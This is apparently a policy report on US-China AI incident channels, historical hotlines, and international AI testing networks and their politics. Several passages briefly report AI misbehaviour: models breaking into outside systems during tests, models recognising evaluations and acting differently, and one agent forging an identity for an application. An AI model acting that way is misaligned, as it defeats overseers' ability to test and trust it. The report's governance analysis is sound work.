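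The Chinese list includes a separate promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." An error like the one about the cargo ship could fall under either arrangement, since it involved a faulty AI report and an imminent military operation.

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that the dialogue could not "be allowed to drift toward global governance," according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). An alert system can work within that limit, but a joint inspectorate for AI laboratories probably could not.

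玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, cited a person involved in the Chinese negotiations as saying that time had been short in September and that the two countries would take up concrete issues in their November AI dialogue. The commentary suggested starting with shared definitions of major risks and rules on which incidents to report. Bessent told an audience in New York on November 10 that, on Trump's instructions, work had begun on a new round of dialogue. Sputnik reported him as saying that the two governments were setting up a direct channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents. According to EconoTimes, he also wanted to discuss checks on advanced systems before release.

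It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. Huxiu had reported in September that it would be held in Shenzhen, where the presidents were also due to meet. Two days before their meeting, the governments had still not announced a date for the exchange. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quoted Xi as wanting more communication and coordination on AI's safety risks, but did not mention the dialogue or the channel. Bessent, back in Washington, promoted the understanding on military decisions instead. On November 24, a photo caption accompanying Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as set for November.

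Officials may have met without publicity, which would suit a technical subject. They may also count the presidents' own conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange, since neither text said who had to take part. Or the meeting may have been delayed. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described warm gestures between the presidents but also unresolved disputes over AI chips and export controls, which were at least one obvious reason to postpone it.

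This history gives the authority claim some support. The two leaders approved new talks in May, their next meeting gave officials a date to work toward, and within six days China accepted an idea it had not publicly endorsed on September 20. But a Treasury secretary made the proposal, and the leaders' approval did not settle how it would work. Biden and Xi had also approved AI talks in November 2023, and those led to the Geneva session that Singer judged unproductive, so a leader's approval can bring officials together without giving them much to agree on.

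### What counts as an incident

The two governments have not published a threshold for an alert, and Bessent's descriptions differ somewhat. In September he spoke of AI incidents that could affect national security, which might include criminals attacking a bank with anyone's model. In November, according to EconoTimes, he spoke of one government notifying the other about an incident involving its own models. Under that version, it is unclear who would have to report an attack by a gang in a third country using a Chinese model that anyone can download.

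A low threshold for alerts would overwhelm the people who receive them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, recorded 306 cases of AI systems slipping out of control in July 2026, according to Huxiu, or about ten a day. Most were presumably too minor to concern another government. Suppose that 300 incidents occur in a month and 3 of them are dangerous. A rule that flags 90 percent of the dangerous incidents and 5 percent of the rest would produce about 18 alerts a month, fewer than 3 of them for dangerous incidents. Flagging only 1 percent of the rest would cut the total to about 6, but a rule that strict would probably also miss more of the dangerous incidents.

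These figures are invented, but any real threshold involves the same choice. Specialists can estimate how many false alarms and missed warnings each rule would produce. Deciding how many missed warnings to accept is a political judgment, and Washington and Beijing may judge differently. Huxiu identifies a further dispute over who decides whether an incident seriously threatens national security. China wants equal treatment and does not want the United States to set the definition alone.

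Neither government has said who would staff the channel. Bessent has led for the Americans, and no Chinese body had clearly taken on the equivalent role when Huxiu wrote about it. A finance ministry can negotiate such a channel, but most people who can tell a runaway model from a routine software failure work in AI companies, intelligence agencies and testing institutes, so someone has to be able to reach them at night.

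It is also unclear what either government must do after an alert. The sender might have to switch off the model, preserve its records or answer questions. The recipient might have to refrain from retaliating while investigators work. The Chinese commentary on the November talks said the rules should cover deadlines, the information to be shared and the consequences of failing to report. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack common criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

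Governments also have reasons not to report AI incidents to each other. To report the cargo ship episode, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake. A government will make such an admission only if it expects silence to do more harm, for example because the other side is about to find out anyway. Mistrust makes this harder. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers were using them, according to AsiaOne. A Chinese official who reported a model's misbehavior could reasonably worry that the report would be used for another such remark. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

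### Hotlines and notices before AI

The closest precedent is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in September 1987 to open. At their 1985 summit in Geneva, President Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had asked experts to study the idea, and their foreign ministers later signed the agreement. The leaders had had a hotline since 1963, but the centers handled more routine messages. Duty officers in Washington and Moscow sent each other notices of missile launches, and later of the inspections and weapons movements that arms treaties required them to report. Both governments had settled in advance what needed a notice and what it had to contain, so the officers could send one without a new decision from either leader.

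In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use the link for cyber incidents as well. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election, and the message arrived but did not end the dispute.

Routine notices also depend on the wider relationship. In 2023, Russia suspended participation in New START, the last treaty limiting U.S. and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It stopped sending the notices the treaty required but said it would keep announcing ballistic missile launches under an older agreement. The notices it kept protect both sides from an immediate and disastrous misunderstanding, which suggests that an AI channel should begin with incidents that one government could mistake for an attack.

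The nuclear centers had an advantage that an AI channel lacks, because a government that failed to announce a missile launch risked being caught by satellites or radar. These can't detect a model escaping from its developer's servers, so if one government conceals an AI incident, the other may never know. This will make the habit of reporting harder to establish.

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, signed by the United States and China in 1998, set up regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, where officers review dangerous encounters and discuss how to avoid more. The agreement did not prevent the collision between an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter in April 2001, which killed the Chinese pilot. China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days, and the American ambassador struggled at first to get Chinese officials to take his calls. Officials discussed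 the accident under the agreement months later.

The talks have continued, with interruptions, for more than 25 years. China canceled the 2022 meetings after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and the two militaries did not meet again under the agreement until April 2024. The forum has outlasted several presidents, which supports the claim that such talks are steady, but Beijing suspended it during a confrontation, when an accident at sea would have been especially dangerous.

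The 2023 balloon incident showed the limits of a crisis line. On February 4, American aircraft shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina. The Pentagon said that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with the Chinese defense minister, Wei Fenghe, and that China declined. China's defense ministry later said the United States had not created a suitable atmosphere for the conversation.

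The equipment worked and the caller was senior. A common explanation for such silences is that Chinese officials cannot speak for Beijing until the top leadership has settled on a position. If so, the episode supports part of the authority claim, since even a defense minister may need approval from above to take a call. But the presidents were no quicker to talk, and Biden and Xi did not speak until they met in California that November.

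A telephone call is also harder to handle than a written notice. A minister who answers a call has to respond to accusations immediately and may say something that commits the government, while a duty officer who receives a notice only has to acknowledge it and pass it on. An AI channel would be more likely to work if the first message required only an acknowledgement and any negotiation came later.

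### The case for routine contact

Kelly and his coauthors at the Institute for Security and Technology argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. Godek and Elmgren offer a more detailed plan in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. They propose a standing body modeled partly on the maritime agreement, and argue that the two countries can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope stays narrow and both sides benefit.

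The proposed body would first develop shared definitions of AI risks and incidents. Its members would also exchange information routinely, agree on how to notify each other and review incidents afterward. A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, cybersecurity specialists and industry representatives. Existing military channels would handle problems with AI in ships, aircraft and other physical systems.

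The plan deals with several gaps in the September agreement. People who have already argued about what counts as an incident will spend less time on that question during one. Regular meetings also show officials how their counterparts normally write and behave, so they may notice when a message is unusual. Reviews would help them revise the threshold if the channel produced too many false alarms or missed something serious.

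Including industry in the subgroups matters because companies hold most of the evidence. In the Australian case, even two governments with an excellent hotline would have had to ask OpenAI what its model had been doing. But companies have secrets to protect and may face lawsuits, and American firms would be wary of explaining a weakness in front of Chinese competitors.

AI meetings based on Godek and Elmgren's maritime model would also be vulnerable to political disputes. Beijing could cancel them over Taiwan, as it canceled the maritime meetings, and Washington could withdraw over espionage or chip smuggling. Leaders could reduce that risk by promising to keep the alert line open even when they suspend other talks. Specialists can recommend such a promise, but only their political superiors can make it. China's conduct in 2022 and 2023 gives reason to doubt that the promise would hold in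 a serious confrontation.

### Orders to companies at home

A US president has more direct power over American companies than over the Chinese government. Executive Order 14409, from mid-2026, provides for government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Of the five stages, this is early detection, since specialists can look for dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold the model back.

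The order divides the work much as one would expect from the emergency stages. A president can tell agencies to prioritize testing and choose which of them lead, which matters when several agencies want to lead or none does. The tests depend on people who know how to make a model misbehave, and an agency without them can do little with a 30-day window.

A check just before release also comes too late for incidents during development. The OpenAI model that entered the Australian service was still being trained and evaluated, so government testers who received it shortly before launch would have started work after the incident. Covering the development period would require earlier access to models or a duty to report accidents in the laboratory.

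The administration's restrictions on Anthropic's newest models, also from mid-2026, are closer to an emergency measure because they apply to particular systems from one company. The executive branch can restrict a product faster than Congress can pass a law. How much a restriction achieves depends heavily on where the model is. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off users almost immediately, but nobody can recall a model after thousands of people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

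Even where government power is necessary, a president may not have to exercise it personally. The Commerce Department has standing authority over exports and used it in November 2026 to limit China's remote access to advanced chips through data centers abroad. Legislators or the president can grant departments similar powers for AI emergencies in advance. A president would then be needed mainly when departments disagreed or when the response went beyond what existing rules allowed.

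### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, handled a serious security problem without any such powers. On October 21 they released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, which security researchers had reported after audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026).

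Word of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. Nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

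Researchers found the flaws, the maintainers wrote the fix, and site operators decided whether to restrict access while they installed it. Attribution hardly mattered, because the flaws needed fixing no matter who might exploit them. No head of government had to approve any of these steps, and waiting for approval would have given attackers more time. There were no mass attacks in the first five days, but this doesn't prove that the response prevented them, since the flaws may have been hard to exploit on real sites. Still, the episode shows that people other than leaders can respond to an AI-related emergency.

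Conditions were favorable, though. A repair existed, and the operators who had to install it were protecting their own sites, which they could also take offline without asking anyone. If a model were running on servers whose owner refused to stop it, engineers elsewhere could defend their own systems but could not lawfully shut down the owner's. If the servers were in the country where the damage occurred, a court or regulator might be able to compel the owner. If they were in China and the damage was in the United States, American officials would need Beijing's help, and in 2023 Beijing refused a call from the US defense secretary.

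## How technical bodies work and what they have produced

Since 2024, specialists from ten governments have published three joint tests of AI models and a shared testing guide, without a president or prime minister taking part. Other specialists have written a scientific assessment of AI risks and a questionnaire for AI companies. This work supports the case for technical venues only if people outside those venues act on it.

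### Why specialists might agree

In *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992), political scientist Peter Haas described one way experts can lead governments to adopt similar policies. An *epistemic community* is a network of professionals with recognized expertise who share certain values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence and a practical goal. Politicians turn to these professionals for advice when they do not understand a problem. When experts in several countries belong to the same community, their governments hear similar advice and may adopt similar policies without much bargaining. In earlier work on the Mediterranean, Haas found that coastal states did the most to control pollution where marine scientists had gained influence inside the government.

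Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law, looked at officials rather than scientists in *A New World Order* (2004). People who do the same job in different governments, such as bank supervisors, often deal with each other directly instead of going through foreign ministries. Over repeated meetings they trade information, learn whose work to trust and borrow each other's methods. The Basel Committee of bank supervisors has no legal authority, but its rules on bank capital have spread widely because its members applied them in their own countries.

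Small steps make agreement easier. Two institutes that disagree about how to score a math test can settle it by reading each other's code, and neither government loses anything. But specialists may agree easily only while nobody stands to lose. AI institutes also have less power than the Basel comparison suggests, because a bank supervisor can order a bank to hold more capital, while most AI institutes cannot order a developer to do anything.

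### A cautious start

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission statement* (2024) lists four priorities: research, testing, guidance and including more countries. The founding members planned to share research findings and domestic test results "as appropriate," which left each member free to share nothing. For guidance, they hoped to develop common ways of interpreting tests.

At the launch in San Francisco that November, governments and philanthropies also committed more than $11 million to research on the risks of AI-generated content, such as fraud and fake sexual images, according to *Launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, a fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency. The United States became the network's first chair. The members also agreed that assessments of AI risk should be reproducible, meaning that someone else could repeat them and get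 the same answer, though three members had just found this hard to achieve.

### One model, different scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Their experts met weekly. The results below come from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

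| Institute | Math problems, percent correct | Reading test, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

The math test, GSM8K, consists of word problems for schoolchildren. The American and Singaporean teams showed the model the same eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first scores were 6.5 points apart, or about 86 of the test's 1,319 problems. The American team estimated its margin of error at 0.5 points, so chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

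The teams exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings, the limit on reply length and the method a program used to extract the final answer from each reply. If the model solves a problem correctly and finishes with "so she has 18 eggs left," a program that looks for the last number marks the answer right, but one that searches for a phrase such as "the answer is" finds nothing and marks it wrong. The model also loses the point if the length limit cuts off its reply before the last line. Once the teams had aligned their settings, Singapore's score was within 0.2 points of the American one.

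The reading test, SQuAD2.0, produced a disagreement that no debugging could remove. It asks questions about a passage, including some that the passage does not answer. The *F1 score* compares the words in the model's answer with those in a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's words that match the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the model included. If the reference is one word and the model puts that word in a five-word sentence, precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. Telling the model to answer briefly could therefore raise its score without improving its reading comprehension.

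The American, British and Singaporean teams tested the same model on the same questions. The American team spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason before answering. The other two gave basic instructions and did not ask for reasoning. The American score was more than 9 points above the British one.

Which method is better depends on the purpose. Basic instructions may give a fair picture of what an ordinary user gets. Someone worried about a skilled attacker would optimize the instructions to find out the most the model can do. If a law applied to every model scoring above 80, it would cover this one by Washington's result but not by London's or Singapore's. Governments that want a common rule about dangerous abilities would first have to agree on details as small as how the instructions are written.

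The three teams behaved much as Slaughter would predict, meeting often and sharing their code with each other. They had little reason not to, because the model was already public and the tests were so old that good models scored close to the maximum.

### Languages and agents

The American institute had also tested Llama in 14 languages and found it much weaker in Swahili and Yoruba than in English. For the second exercise, which the Network published in February 2025, members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts tested whether the models would help with crime, invade privacy or violate copyright, and whether users could bypass the models' safeguards. Singapore ran the models, and each institute reviewed the replies in languages its staff knew.

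*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found 85.1 percent of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7 percent of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English. The more useful finding for testers is that a third AI model, which graded the same replies automatically, disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of Japanese replies and 15 percent of Telugu ones. Often it had approved a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information.

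Knowledge of local law also mattered. Canadian reviewers, who handled Cantonese, pointed out that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not test for copyright violation in Canada, where the copyright expired in 2016.

The exercise also had a cybersecurity part, for which members agreed on how to prompt the model before they began. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time compared with the pilot. This is a modest example of officials learning from repeated contact.

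The third exercise, in July 2025, covered *agents*, AI systems that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. The Network had had no settled chair since the Paris summit in February, according to slides from Korea AISI, South Korea's institute. The other nine members went ahead without the United States, though the cybersecurity part used an American version of one test.

Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used 156 tasks in each of nine languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that one agent passed about 46 percent of its tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. The pass rate reflects competence as well as safety, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30 percent of the harmless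 tasks ended in failures of execution.

Britain led the cybersecurity part, in which two models attempted hacking challenges. Doubling the text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), barely helped. Making the output more random hurt one model and hardly affected the other. The testers found bugs in their own test environments in 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by Britain's AI Security Institute. A regulator who relied on the scores alone might have underestimated the models' hacking ability.

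The Network completed these three exercises within about nine months. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the Network's published work in November 2026 and found no later exercise.

### From joint tests to written guidance

Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and adopted the Network's new name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to evolving priorities. Britain became the Network's coordinator. In February 2026 the Network published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

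The members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods so that others can repeat the work, check transcripts for errors and state how uncertain the results are. The need for these practices was clear from the pilot. The members did not agree on what evaluators should publish or withhold, or on whether a test needs a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to harm.

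That division fits the small-stakes explanation. Good record-keeping takes some government staff time, but a disclosure rule could expose a company's weaknesses or an intelligence agency's methods.

The Network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The document is for outside evaluators who test models for businesses and governments. It covers how to choose an existing test, check that it measures what it is meant to measure, draw out a model's full ability and find errors in the evaluators' own code. It also instructs evaluators to compare automatic grades with human judgments on a sample of replies, which matches what members had learned from the Japanese and Telugu results.

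The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) covers only tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It excludes agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards and tests of how a model tends to behave. It also excludes the interpretation of results, which was one of the Network's original aims. The models that broke into outside systems during tests in 2026 were acting as agents, so the guide is least useful for the kind of failure that most alarmed governments that year. Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

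Individual institutes have published their own answers to some of the open questions. The Government of Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favors openness, with exceptions for material such as datasets on biological weapons, but it gives the view of only one of the ten institutes.

### What the Network has changed

The first two exercises could not have affected a release decision, because all three models were already public. In the second, the Network warned readers not to treat the results as evidence that a model was safe to release. The reports also do not disclose which model earned which score. A customer choosing between Mistral Large and Gemma 2 learns that one was clearly safer, but not which one. This probably makes cooperation easier but removes most of the pressure on the developers.

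So far, existing rules and standards seem to have shaped the Network's work more than the Network has shaped them. Its guide builds on a draft from NIST and cites the testing requirements in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The points of agreement reflected many of the US institute's own efforts, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). The Network may come to have more influence on rules and standards, since G7 digital ministers promised in May 2026 to hold discussions with its members and others on making different frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare.

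Individual institutes have had more direct effects by working with companies. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed both within one business day. This is the kind of evidence needed to support the steadiness claim, but it came from a bilateral arrangement, not the ten-member Network.

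### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, reviews existing research and involves no new tests. The British government commissions it, according to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and at Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat.

More than 30 people wrote the February 2026 edition under Bengio, its chair. Outside specialists reviewed early chapter drafts. The combined draft then went to a panel of government nominees, a group of senior scientists, and reviewers from civil society and from companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers considered these comments but had full discretion over the text, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

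Governments have much less control over the AI report than over the reports of the UN's climate panel, whose summaries they approve line by line. No government can strike a sentence from the AI report, but none has endorsed its findings either, so a minister who dislikes them can ignore them without breaking a commitment. The report also contains no policy recommendations.

Governments back the report mainly by nominating someone to the panel. Thirty countries did so for the first full edition in January 2025, including the United States and China. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations backed the 2026 edition. China was again among them, but the United States declined. The 2026 edition covers only risks from the most capable systems and drops topics such as copyright and environmental damage, partly to avoid duplicating the work of a new UN scientific panel.

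Haas would expect the report to influence policy through the people involved, and there are signs of this. Bengio also chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. Rishi Bommasani and Scott Singer, both in the 2026 writing group, helped lead the writing of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which helped shape that state's law on frontier developers. Velasco, who has written extensively about the summits, is also in the 2026 writing group.

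The report's own effect is harder to establish, because the same experts might have given Brussels and Sacramento the same advice without it. The report states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. This shows that test results can affect a release, but the report only recorded those decisions afterward.

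### The Hiroshima reporting framework

In 2023, under Japan's presidency, the G7 adopted a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. The next year it asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, to find ways to monitor whether companies applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

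In February 2025, the OECD launched a questionnaire based on the code's 11 actions. Companies use it to describe how they identify and manage risks, report incidents and share information. The first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

A second version followed on May 28, 2026. It is simpler, also covers agents, and asks different questions depending on whether a company builds models, makes applications or only uses AI. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 organizations had promised to complete it and that those that did so by September 1 would be included in the next review.

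The higher number does not mean the framework covers more of frontier AI. The organizations include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also the operator of the Paris metro and a preparatory school. Anthropic and Google were among the first companies to commit in 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, but neither was on the May 2026 list. The OECD accepts submissions at any time, so they may have reported since.

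Outside the OECD, the framework mainly puts companies' descriptions of their own practices in one place and a common format, so that customers can compare them and journalists can later check whether a company did what it described. But a company can complete the questionnaire without changing anything it does. The questionnaire does not set a level of risk at which a company must hold back a model, and there is no penalty for leaving it blank. The G7's digital ministers commended the new version, although the leaders' texts the following month did not mention it.

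### Access, power and unequal members

In the United States, government testers can examine a company's unreleased model only if the company agrees. CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Executive Order 14409 leaves early access voluntary and expressly rules out a licensing requirement, as Brookings points out. The order also puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the new system for obtaining models and gives NIST, CAISI's parent body, only a consultative role. The government's main specialists in testing models may therefore have little say over that system.

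Neither the Network nor the OECD can demand access to a model to evaluate it. The EU is an exception within the Network, since its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand such access to general-purpose models. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, can summarize only what companies and researchers choose to publish.

Even full access would not guarantee an accurate result. Bengio and colleagues warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The Network had seen hints of this in its third exercise, when agents sometimes remarked that their surroundings were simulated. One agent produced a fake identity for a government application and described the task as an exercise.

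Members also have very different resources. Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran some tests. Kenya and Canada translated prompts, reviewed replies and wrote analyses, but there is no record of either running a model.

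Canada is rich, so money cannot be the whole explanation, and the public record does not show whether either country wanted a larger role. Kenya did contribute ten new fraud tasks to the third exercise, covering phishing and impersonation. Singapore then ran them and judged the results with its own scoring system.

This arrangement also has a technical drawback. The automatic graders in that exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India, where most speakers of Telugu and Hindi live, is not a member of the Network. Kenyan reviewers could spot the errors in Kiswahili but did not control the graders that made them.

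## Whether technical bodies escape partisan conflict

In June 2026, Trump administration officials told CAISI, the American institute that tests AI models, to stop publishing its reviews. A month earlier, CAISI had looked like a good example of a technical body that stays steady through political change. It had outlasted a change of government and a new name, and had just added three large companies to its testing program.

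### How to shield a technical body

A government can try to keep politics out of a technical body in five main ways. It can give the body a neutral name, limit its mandate to measurement, house it in an agency with a reputation for neutrality, fix its funding for several years, and have its experts refrain from recommending policy.

A dull name gives a technical body's opponents less to attack, since few politicians will campaign against "measurement." But a minister can quickly change the name, and any word can fall out of favor. "Artificial intelligence" seemed a safe choice until Trump ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead, according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

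A mandate to measure keeps specialists out of arguments about what the law should require, but politicians can still choose what the specialists measure. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, for example, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

A new technical body can benefit from its host agency's reputation. CAISI sits inside NIST, which has worked on measurement since 1901 and does not regulate AI companies. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and the president picks the commerce secretary. NIST's reputation protects it only as long as the president and the secretary care about that reputation.

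Multi-year funding spares a body from defending its budget every year, but a later government can reopen the funding decision. Steady funding also doesn't guarantee that the work will continue. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American institute still gets $10 million a year even though it has stopped publishing its research.

Experts who never recommend a policy are harder to accuse of taking sides. However, ministers can easily ignore evidence that comes without advice, and choosing which risks to discuss first can influence policy almost as much as a recommendation.

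### The Paris backlash

The phrase "AI safety" had partisan associations in the United States before the Paris summit. President Biden's administration had created the American institute and run an AI program that covered discrimination and misinformation as well as weapons. In their 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas," and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

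Vance brought this dispute to the Paris summit on February 11, 2025, saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry and promised that American AI would stay free of ideological bias. Reuters reported that the US delegation did not include staff from the safety institute.

The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, which about 60 countries, including China, endorsed. The statement barely covered the dangers of frontier AI, so the refusals are weak evidence of a joint rejection of AI safety. The British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security, while Vance had objected to regulation, so the two governments seem to have declined for different reasons.

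### Three changes of name

Three days after Vance's speech, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* described the change as a signal that the institute would focus on national security. Technology Secretary Peter Kyle said the institute's work would not change, but the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse of AI and kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

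Commerce Secretary Lutnick announced the American change on June 3, 2025, in much more combative language. "Censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security," he said in *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025). The duties that followed were less dramatic. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons.

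CAISI would assess foreign AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and track international competition. It would also oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments and help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. An institute that lobbies for its country's companies abroad will find it harder to present itself as a neutral judge of their products.

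Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the institute's core mission as continuing under a new name. Paulo Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece listed by the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability toward speed and competitiveness.

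The Network was the last to drop "safety" from its name, in December 2025. According to a draft document described in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025), the change reflected a "re-focus" of the Network's priorities. The ten members stayed the same. The new name may have made it easier for the United States, which had not taken part in the July exercise, to contribute to the Network's later work, but the timing alone does not prove this.

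| | British institute | American institute | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £100 million to start in 2023; roughly $80 million a year in 2026 | Up to $10 million in 2024; $10 million a year in 2026 | Members pay for their own work |
| Staff | Over 30 technical staff in May 2024; over 100 in 2025 | Small before and after, with departures by 2026 | Members' own staff |
| Remit | Kept severe risks, dropped bias, added criminal misuse | Kept cyber, biological and chemical risks; added foreign models and American commercial interests | Kept shared testing methods |
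| Published work | Tests of leading models, before and after | Joint reports with Britain on American models before; reports on Chinese models after, with a halt in June 2026 | Three joint tests before; points of agreement and a testing guide after |

ABC News, the source of the British figure for 2026, puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. The British institute grew after it was renamed, while the American budget stayed the same. Neither renaming ended tests for the most severe risks.

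Readers who care mainly about catastrophes could conclude that the new names protected the important work, but those who care about discrimination would conclude the opposite, because the British government dropped that subject in the same announcement. The American institute's remit was already shifting before its name changed. In March 2025, three months before the change, Wired reported that NIST had told the institute's outside partners to stop referring to AI safety and fairness and to prioritize reducing "ideological bias."

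The institute's public work also changed. In late 2024, it had published evaluations of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, conducted jointly with Britain. Its best-known report under the new name, in September 2025, criticized the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The institute still tested American models, but the public learned less about the results.

### The American institute's agreements

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the American institute test major new models before and after release. No law required these agreements, and the incoming administration could have abandoned them, but it kept both on revised terms. A spokesperson called them "ongoing" in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

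On May 5, 2026, the institute announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers could see what the underlying model could do. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified settings.

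A task force from the Biden years also survived. The old institute had set it up to bring together testers from the defense, energy and intelligence agencies, among others. The task force was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

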